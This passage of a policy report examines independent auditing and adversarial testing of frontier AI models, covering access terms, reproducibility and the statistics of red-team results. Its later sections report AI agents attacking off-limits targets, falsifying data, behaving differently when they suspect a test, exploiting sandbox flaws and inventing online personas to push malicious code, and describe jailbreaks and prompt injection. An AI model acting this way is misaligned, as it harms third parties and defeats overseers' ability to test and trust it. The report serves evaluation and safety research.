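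A developer that controls an audit's scope can direct attention away from its weakest area, as OpenAI could when its agreement with METR excluded earlier incidents. An auditor can then answer the agreed question correctly and still leave readers with the wrong impression of the company.

Developers who control publication can distort the public record of audits, even if every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, four of them critical, and developers block three of the critical ones. The public then sees seven reviews, one of them critical, so the share of critical reviews appears to be 14 percent when it is really 40 percent.

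Anthropic's terms with METR changed a good deal in the autumn of 2026:

| Engagement | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August report, published October 20 | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of research acceleration, published November 5 | Internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
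| Employee-like access, announced October 15 | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | No veto; could redact only narrow categories set in advance |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses the veto and states that Anthropic made no redactions. That is reassuring about this review, but it can't show whether the prospect of a veto affected how the reviewers wrote it.

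Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the information and report their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic may redact several kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

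These are much better terms, but Anthropic wrote them for itself and can offer less to the next evaluator. Standard terms across the industry would make audits easier to compare. They could rule out vetoes, limit redactions to a published list, set a deadline for the developer's comments and let the auditor choose which records to sample. An independent mediator could settle disputes about access. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst and report the refusal. Brundage and colleagues note that this is established practice in financial auditing.

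METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with all four companies taking part. For each company, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A standard statement like this takes one sentence and lets readers compare developers directly.

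### Researchers without a contract

Many people who test AI models have no agreement with the developer. The terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which adversarial tests require. A developer that notices such attempts may close the tester's account. Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that the image company Midjourney banned Southen, who had been testing whether its model would reproduce scenes from films. Testers also risk lawsuits or prosecution under American laws against unauthorised computer access, though it is unclear how far these laws apply to someone who only types unusual requests into a model.

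*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for applicants, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against bans, to stop criminals from posing as researchers.

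In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed adding a system for handling the results. Researchers would file standard reports of flaws, and a central body would pass them on to every affected developer, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others.

Developers have adopted parts of this. Those that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promised not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as leaving confidential user data alone. A developer can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the developer decides whose applications to accept, so a researcher it turns away gets little from the promise.

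Stanford HAI found in 2025 that no major developer offered researchers comprehensive protection. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling on developers and lawmakers to introduce safe harbours. They proposed protecting only researchers who followed established good practice, and warned against leaving a gap in liability. They argued that if a careless test damaged somebody's systems, the victim should still be able to claim compensation.

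### The case against opening the doors

Every outsider with access to a developer's systems is another person whom a thief could bribe, trick or hack. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and other thefts have probably gone unreported. Stolen weights are especially dangerous because the thief can run the model without its safeguards. An auditor who works with several competitors could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the material.

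Practical arrangements can reduce most of these risks. Auditors rarely need their own copy of the weights, because they can run experiments on the developer's machines. They can also work in the company's offices on monitored laptops. Companies planning a merger already let small "clean teams" read each other's secrets, and keep those teams out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

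Technical methods could give auditors more access. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a system that runs an evaluation inside a protected area of a chip, so that the developer can't see the test and the evaluator can't copy the model. So far it has worked only on small models that no customer uses.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, since an auditor who learns a training method will still know it after the audit. Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions also goes beyond commercial secrecy. If the evidence would help other developers speed up their research, publishing it could worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a strong reason to withhold some details from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from every other independent reader.

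Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full assessment. A permanent arrangement would be less haphazard. At AAL-3, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Even a small public agency with that power could have read METR's redacted evidence and told the public whether it supported the finding about bottlenecks.

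## How can an adversarial test be published so others can repeat it?

Unless a sceptic can repeat a published adversarial test, readers still have to take the auditor's word for the result. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an AI testing standard, defines testing as measurement by a specified and repeatable procedure. By that definition, a week of improvised attacks by skilled people isn't a test, although they may find something important.

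In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using red teaming to show that a model can do something dangerous and using it to measure how often attacks succeed. A single verified case can prove that the model has the dangerous capability, without any statistics. Claims about how often attacks succeed, or that they don't succeed, need much more careful reporting.

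### Three ways to repeat a test

If testers report that a model completed 2 of 40 simulated attacks, another team could rerun the test with the same tasks, software and model version. A similar score would suggest that the testers reported honestly and ran the test correctly. It wouldn't show that the tasks were well made, because a missing file could make a task impossible in both runs.

The other team could instead repeat the test independently, by writing 40 new tasks to the same description and building its own software. If the model completed 12 of those, the original score probably depended on the particular tasks or on how the testers set up the model.

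Researchers could also test the same conclusion with a different method. For example, to find out whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, they could give it to one group of people but not another and compare how long each group takes to complete a simulated attack. Getting the same result from two methods with different weaknesses is stronger evidence than getting it by repeating one method many times.

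Other researchers need the original tasks, the code and the same model to rerun a test. They need only a precise description of the tasks and the grading rules to repeat it independently, and little more than a precise claim and access to the model to check the conclusion by a different method. Testers who have to keep their tasks secret can therefore still let others check their conclusion.

### What the report has to state

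| What to state | Why it changes the result |
|---|---|
| Threat being tested | A model that can't help a beginner may still help an expert |
| Exact model version | Developers update models, sometimes under the same product name |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can hide an ability that the model has |
| Tools and surrounding software | A model with the right tools can finish tasks that it otherwise can't |
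| Attacker's skill and budget | Skilled, patient attackers find weaknesses that others miss |
| Number of attempts | More tries give more chances of success |
| Grading method | A grader can miss real failures or flag harmless answers |
| Failed and discarded runs | Testers can otherwise publish only the run they like |
| Who could edit or veto the report | Readers may be seeing only the results that a developer allowed |

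A vague description of the threat can invalidate a test. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. The study had reported attack success rates of over 80 percent on these requests against two OpenAI models. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Readers could spot this problem because the earlier study had published its requests.

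*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. If a test can't be published in full, the standard asks for at least one example question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. It also asks developers to state what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose that score before or after they ran the test.

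A product name isn't enough to identify the model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) notes that commercial models change through regular updates, though OpenAI promises not to alter the outputs of "pinned" versions, which have a date in their name. The hosting company matters too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from government institutes in nine countries and the EU, warns that hosts may serve the same model with materially different abilities. For example, a host may store the parameters less precisely to save money.

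OpenAI (2026) explained in August that testers lower a model's safeguards in some cybersecurity tests to measure what the model can do. A high score in such a test doesn't show that ordinary users could get the same help. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both with and without safeguards.

The token budget can greatly affect a model's test score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so that score was only a lower limit on what the model could do. OpenAI recommends describing such scores as lower limits in reports.

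Unreported runs can make a weak result look strong. If a model's safeguards fail in 5 percent of attacks, a test of 40 attacks will find no failures about 13 percent of the time. A developer that ran the test ten times would have about a 75 percent chance of getting at least one perfect run to publish. Testers can also mislead themselves by adjusting their methods until the score looks right. The International Network's guide therefore tells them to adjust their methods on one set of tasks, typically 70 to 80 percent of the total, and to keep the rest unseen until the final test.

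### When the grader is wrong

People can't read every answer in a large test, so testers often use another AI model to grade them. If α is the true rate at which attacks succeed, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = c × α + w × (1 − α)

Here c is the share of successful attacks that the grader counts as successes, and w is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

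Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe models. Attacks succeed against each half the time, and the grader is right about 80 percent of the answers from each, yet the measured attack success rates are 46 percent for one model and 60 percent for the other. The grader catches 76 percent of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless answers. For the second model, those figures are 90 and 30 percent. The grader's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report its errors separately for each model and each kind of attack.

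Wrong flags matter most when real successes are rare. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds and the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of the others as successes, the measured rate will be about eleven times the true rate. A person should therefore check every success the grader reports and a random sample of the failures.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and every attempt fails. This doesn't prove that the safeguards never fail. The highest failure rate, p, that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent level comes from

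(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent. If the safeguards really failed 1 percent of the time, testers would still see 300 clean attempts in a row about once in 20 tests. A quick approximation for any clean test is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

A failure rate of 1 percent sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. With K independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

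1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A test in which all 300 attempts fail is therefore compatible with safeguards that a patient attacker would usually defeat. The true success rate could also be far lower, but the test can't show that.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of success in 100 tries at that rate |
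|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

When a test does find failures, the estimated failure rate is also uncertain. If a model completes 2 of 40 simulated attacks, the measured rate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 17 percent.

Two results also need the same number of tries to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported success rates of 89 percent for its own attack method and 31 percent for a rival. The paper's own method counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the rival had only a single answer. A method that works 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

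OpenAI's playbook suggests a more practical figure, the expected cost of one success. If each try costs $5 and 1 percent of tries succeed, a success costs $500 on average. A criminal who expects to steal $100,000 would pay that, so a 1 percent success rate isn't reassuring here.

### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that one attempt tells you nothing about the next, but testers often reuse a request with small changes. If they try 30 requests ten times each, and all ten versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, they have learned little more than they would from 30 attempts. The highest plausible failure rate after a clean test would then be about 9.5 percent, not 1 percent. A report should therefore give the number of distinct requests, the number of methods and the total number of attempts. Statistical methods can also help separate the variation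 that comes from the questions from variation that comes from other sources. NIST has tried one such method on 22 language models and three standard tests.

An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across requests. Suppose two models have an average failure rate of 1 percent. One has a 1 percent chance of failing each time it receives any request. The other always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request 100 times has a 63 percent chance of making the first model fail at least once, but only a 1 percent chance with the second. The attacker would do better against the second model by trying 100 different requests.

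Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in an experiment with two older Meta models. As they changed the models' settings, the success rate for a single try mostly stayed around 20 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Readers need results for each request to see this, or at least a chart of how success rates vary across requests.

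Attackers who study each refusal and adjust their next attempt cause a bigger problem, because their hundredth try may be much more likely to succeed than their first. A method that works on one request may also work on almost every other. The UK institute's experts found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to break its rules on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. A test that used only older methods might have produced no failures shortly before that discovery, and more attempts of the same kind would not have revealed the weakness.

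Developers can respond to attackers too. If a monitoring system closes an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1 percent chance per try has only about a 5 percent chance of success before losing the account. But the attacker may have other accounts, and a thief with a copy of the model faces no monitoring. A report should state whether the developer was watching for attacks during the test and whether it could block the testers.

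The 1 percent limit therefore applies only to attacks like those in the test, made by people with similar skill and resources. OpenAI advises evaluators to match the test to the attacker. If a developer claims its safeguards can resist experts, evaluators should use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

### Why a rerun can fail

Some tests become impossible to rerun within a year or two. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) examined six recent papers on attacks against AI agents that operate a computer. In four cases, the developer had retired the model and the researchers had never released the exact attack text, so nobody can fully reproduce the published result. Releasing the text would at least let others try it on newer models, and keeping the old model available would let them try new attacks on it.

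Random variation is a smaller problem. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and their responses still vary when testers turn this off. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared two runs of the same model under identical conditions with the randomness off. Only 12 to 58 percent of the responses were exactly the same, and 1.0 to 4.3 percent switched between refusing and answering.

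The cause was rounding. Computers round the results of long calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles several requests at once, and the mix of requests affects the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change one word in the output, and every later word depends on that one.

The verdicts that flipped nearly cancelled out, so the overall results hardly changed. Anyone rerunning a test should therefore compare rates, not individual answers. But if safeguards fail in only 1 percent of attempts and up to 4 percent of verdicts can flip, the failures in the first run may not appear in the second. Testers should repeat each important case several times and report how often it worked.

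Automated graders can also change between runs, because a grader is usually a commercial model that its developer updates or retires. Testers can protect against this by keeping the full text of every answer, so others can regrade the answers with a different model or by hand. The International Network's guide recommends keeping full records of the answers and the grading, along with the version of the code that produced them.

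Cost is harder to get around. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens would cost $200. A test of 300 attempts would cost $60,000, and one of 6,000 would cost $1.2 million. Few universities could afford to rerun the larger test, but rerunning a random 5 percent of it would cost $60,000. That would probably expose a badly wrong result but provide little evidence about very rare failures. Partial reruns can still be worth paying for, since Gujarat's auditors became more honest when somebody repeated only a fifth of their readings.

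### What should stay secret?

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's July 8, 2026 post *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as open as possible, except with three kinds of material.

The most obvious obstacle to publishing a test in full is that it may contain dangerous information. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain correct answers about how to make one. Testers can withhold these answers and instead explain how they wrote and checked the questions, and provide harmless examples of similar difficulty.

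Successful attacks on a model's safeguards are also risky to publish, because readers could copy them. The Canadian institute would send the details to the developer and to trusted government bodies, and give the public only a general account that doesn't reveal the method.

Ordinary test questions may need protection too. Developers train models on text from the internet, so published questions can end up in the training data. A model may then score well on a test of ability because it was trained on the answers, or look safer than it is on a test of safeguards because it learned to refuse only the published requests.

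Withholding test materials can also hide flaws in a test. The requests about political activity would have been much harder to criticise if they had stayed private. A report should therefore list what the testers withheld and why, and somebody outside the team should check that the reasons are good. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave out sensitive details without losing marks if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and confirms the point in question.

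### Held-out questions and trusted reruns

Testers can guard against leaks by dividing their questions at random, publishing one part and keeping the other secret. Suppose they write 500 harmful requests and publish 100. If a later model refuses 98 percent of the published requests but only 80 percent of the secret ones, its developer probably trained it on the published requests or similar ones.

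The Canadian institute warns that testers have to withhold a large share of the questions for this to work, because a developer can use the published ones to generate thousands of similar questions. The developer can also record the secret questions when testers send them to a model on its servers. To limit this, testers can add new questions each year and retire the old ones, or run the test on computers that the developer doesn't control. The secure chips that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried with OpenMined would make the second option possible, but so far only for small models.

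An independent organisation can rerun a test that the public can't see. The original testers would give it their questions, code, settings and complete records. The organisation would rerun a random sample, regrade some of the answers, and publish a statement of what it checked, how closely the results agreed and what it couldn't confirm. The public would still have to trust this organisation, but a false result would require both teams to make the same mistake or work together to deceive people.

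### Delayed release

Publishing an attack can be less dangerous after a delay, so testers could agree to publish it once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after 90 days if it hasn't. Setting the deadline in advance stops the developer from delaying publication indefinitely by asking for more time.

Delaying publication does little to reduce the risk from information about weapons, which will be just as dangerous in a year. Delay is also risky when the same method works on other companies' models, so testers need to warn those companies before they publish.

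A long delay could also prevent outsiders from ever repeating the test, because the developer may retire the model before the testers release their material. Developers could prevent this by keeping retired models available to approved researchers for a fixed period, perhaps two years. They would have to pay for some computing, but wouldn't have to offer the old models to customers.

### Sealing the plan before the test

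A tester who sees the results first can choose the most flattering way to describe them. Researchers in medicine and psychology deal with this by preregistering their studies, which means recording their plan before they collect data. The International Network's guide treats this as best practice for AI tests too. But if the plan is public, developers could use it to prepare for the test, and criminals could learn what to try.

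A cryptographic hash lets testers commit to a plan without revealing it. A hash function turns any file into a short string of letters and digits. With a secure function, changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards to the file or find another file with the same string. The procedure has five steps:

1. The testers write down the claim, the model version, the number of attempts, the grading rules and the result that would count against the claim.
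2. They add a long random number to the file, so that nobody can identify the plan by guessing its wording and hashing the guesses.
3. They calculate the hash and publish it somewhere that records the date reliably.
4. They run the test.
5. They release the file, and anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

Suppose testers plan 300 attempts, and attacks succeed on the 120th and 250th. If they reported only the first 100, in which no attack succeeded, readers could see from the released plan that 200 attempts were missing.

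Testers can make a test repeatable even if its attack requests are too dangerous to publish. They can publish separate hashes of the requests and the grading rules, then release the rules and keep the requests sealed. A trusted reviewer, or an organisation that reruns the test in a year, could later open the requests and use the hash to confirm that they haven't changed.

A hash proves only that a file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It can't show that the testers followed their plan, or that they hadn't run the test beforehand. They could also publish hashes of ten plans and release only the one that suited the results. A public register would make this harder if it listed every hash from each tester and required an explanation for any plan that wasn't released.

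### Where current guidance falls short

| | International Network, July 2026 | STREAM, August 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 | NIST's blind tests, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Automated tests, mainly of ability | Chemical and biological question sets | Outside tests of ability and safeguards | Models that developers submit for testing on secret data |
| Main requirements | Version, settings, full records, separate data for practice and final test | 28 items, including threat, safeguards, grading and what would change the conclusion | Claim, tools, budget, attempts, safeguards and checks for misleading scores | NIST runs the test and publishes scores with their uncertainty |
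| Adversarial tests | Excluded | Useful but not sufficient | Included | None among the first tasks |
| Secret material | Keep some questions or answers private | Independent body can vouch for it | Testers may omit it for security or confidentiality | NIST keeps the data |

All four are voluntary. Only OpenAI's guidance deals directly with attacks on safeguards, and OpenAI has an interest in how people test its models. Much of its advice is demanding, such as the call for the strongest credible attack. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models' abilities through Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable, since many customers use Codex, but a rival might recommend a different tool.

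OpenAI's list of what to report doesn't include who paid for the test or who could block publication. The STREAM checklist and the International Network's guide also leave out who could block publication. The Canadian institute comes closest, because it wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflicts of interest.

NIST (2026) has done more than the others to solve the problem of leaked questions. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, outside organisations supply private data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST tests every model in the same way. But the programme began with only three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and the scores may not carry over to other tasks. The same arrangement could work for attacks on safeguards if developers agreed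 to take part. However, a developer that expected a bad score would have little reason to volunteer.

Developers leave out important details even when reporting simpler tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with STREAM, which came out later that year. The reports were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria the researchers counted, at least one report partly met each of 16, but none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what result would have changed the conclusion.

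One of their examples shows how much the answer format can affect a test's results. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59 percent on a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When the test's creators used their recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI's report named the easier format, but a reader who didn't know the test would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

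NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft that covers only automated question sets. Guidance on other kinds of tests is due to follow. The International Network will focus next on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The nearest thing to a rule is in the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which requires signatories' evaluations to be reproducible, according to a footnote in the International Network's guide. But the full reports go only to the AI Office, so European officials may be able to have a test repeated when the public can't.

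Testers could use existing guidance without waiting for a new standard. They could use OpenAI's list to describe the attack, use STREAM's to describe the grading and the result that would have changed their minds, and follow the Canadian institute's advice on conflicts of interest. They would also need to state in one sentence who could edit or block the report.

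## What have published adversarial tests found, and when do they mislead?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A rival has the expertise to find weaknesses and no reason to overlook them, but it has a commercial reason to exaggerate them.

Each company did its own testing, apparently without outside funding. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's best at keeping to an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. On difficult factual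 questions they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. VentureBeat reported that in both companies' tests, general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than models that reason before they answer.

OpenAI acknowledged that the comparison was rough. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed attacks on Claude that people had written against OpenAI's own models. Claude may have scored well there partly because nobody had looked for its particular weaknesses.

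### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute (AISI) works with developers and tests their systems by posing as an attacker. It has found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also measured how long its experts needed. For one leading model, an expert took 10 minutes with a method that was already public. For another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" would hide this fortyfold difference in effort and could make safeguards look useless.

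AISI found that progress was uneven. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily, and other kinds of harmful request often got past safeguards much more easily. Open-weight models remained easy to attack. AISI did not name the two models, so a customer who read the results couldn't tell which developer had the weaker safeguards.

Public competitions bring in many more attackers. Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for testing AI security, ran one with AISI in which people attacked AI agents. AISI reports that they found 62,000 vulnerabilities, but that number depends heavily on how many people took part and how long they kept trying. The comparison between models is more useful. Models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attack, so buyers can't assume that a more capable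 model is safer.

Competitions also produce attacks that testers can reuse on later models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Gray Swan tested it on 1,810 attacks from that year's contests. All were indirect prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 8.5 percent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models faced the same attacks, this is decent evidence of improvement, although people who had practised on Astra might have succeeded more often.

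### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. In September 2025 it published results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

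In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to release its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed publicly that a model anyone would soon be able to download could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself.

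K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment can't show whether the American models' safeguards would have done better, because the testers had turned them off to measure what the models could do. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on a single set of 41 tasks.

### No attacks in one test, 60 in another

The most instructive results of 2026 concern whether GPT-6 Astra attacks targets it shouldn't. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test from very difficult hacking tasks and added a honeypot, an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

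AISI ran a similar test and got a different result. It put Astra in simulations of hard cybersecurity tests in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, Astra tried to attack targets outside the test, for example by trying to get malicious code into software that other people use. Astra could not reach any real systems. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

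OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings alongside its own, but it gave AISI's figures only for Astra. On September 28, AISI added that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. On this evidence, Astra did better than its predecessors on OpenAI's test and worse on AISI's, even though both tested whether models stay within limits.

| Exercise | Has anyone repeated it? | Did the developer change anything? |
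|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | No known repeat | OpenAI cited improvements in GPT-5, but had launched it before the results came out |
| AISI's safeguard tests | Not outside AISI, which keeps its attack methods secret | Several companies added safeguards and fixed weaknesses faster |
| Gray Swan's competitions | Gray Swan reuses the attacks on newer models | OpenAI trained Astra to resist this kind of attack |
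| CAISI on DeepSeek and Kimi K3 | Possible in part, since the weights and some of the tasks are public | CAISI reports no response |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra | AISI is running follow-up experiments | OpenAI published the findings; any change to the model is unclear |

### When a model suspects a test

Apollo Research also tested Astra before its release. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times as high. In 41.1 percent of samples at one setting and 50.6 percent at the highest, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

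A model can behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found a "moderate effect" of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally followed safety expectations more closely in such cases, according to Upstox. Anthropic did not think this had caused it to miss important problems.

Suspecting that a scenario is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's simulations were real, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can get hurt, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. But AISI points out that other companies' models had called parts of a real environment simulated before they acted out of bounds. A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation could do real damage.

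Testers mostly detect suspicion by reading the model's reasoning, which works only if the model writes its suspicions down. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones don't, Transluce's leader Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

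OpenAI has tried to get around the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Sol and Astra each redid the last step of every task with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is stronger evidence than Apollo's low rate, although it covers only one kind of work at one company.

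### The price of a realistic test

Using the real internet in a test is more convincing than simulating it, but this went wrong several times in 2026. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access so that the agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented people online to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

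By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, which led agents to believe there was no permitted solution.

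At least one tester besides AISI had this problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular, a security company, disclosed incidents on the same day. According to OpenAI, Irregular had meant to keep its tests off the internet but had set them up wrongly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search for similar behaviour in the records of the company's recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside its sandbox software, which isolates a model from other systems, Anthropic found no model that had broken out to reach something it shouldn't. Models had exploited several mistakes in how the sandboxes were set up, but had not compromised any outside system.

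AISI will now grant internet access only where someone has justified it, instead of by default. That protects the public, but tests without the internet are less informative. An agent that can't download a tool may fail at something it could do outside the test, and an agent given a simulated internet may notice that it isn't real. AISI's test of Astra had the second weakness, because other AI models faked every website and reply.

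As a compromise, AISI is building finer controls, so that an agent can reach only what a test requires, and will monitor each test as it runs. Anthropic's compromise is a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The tester then learns that the agent tried to escape, but not how far it would have gone.

### Training on the test

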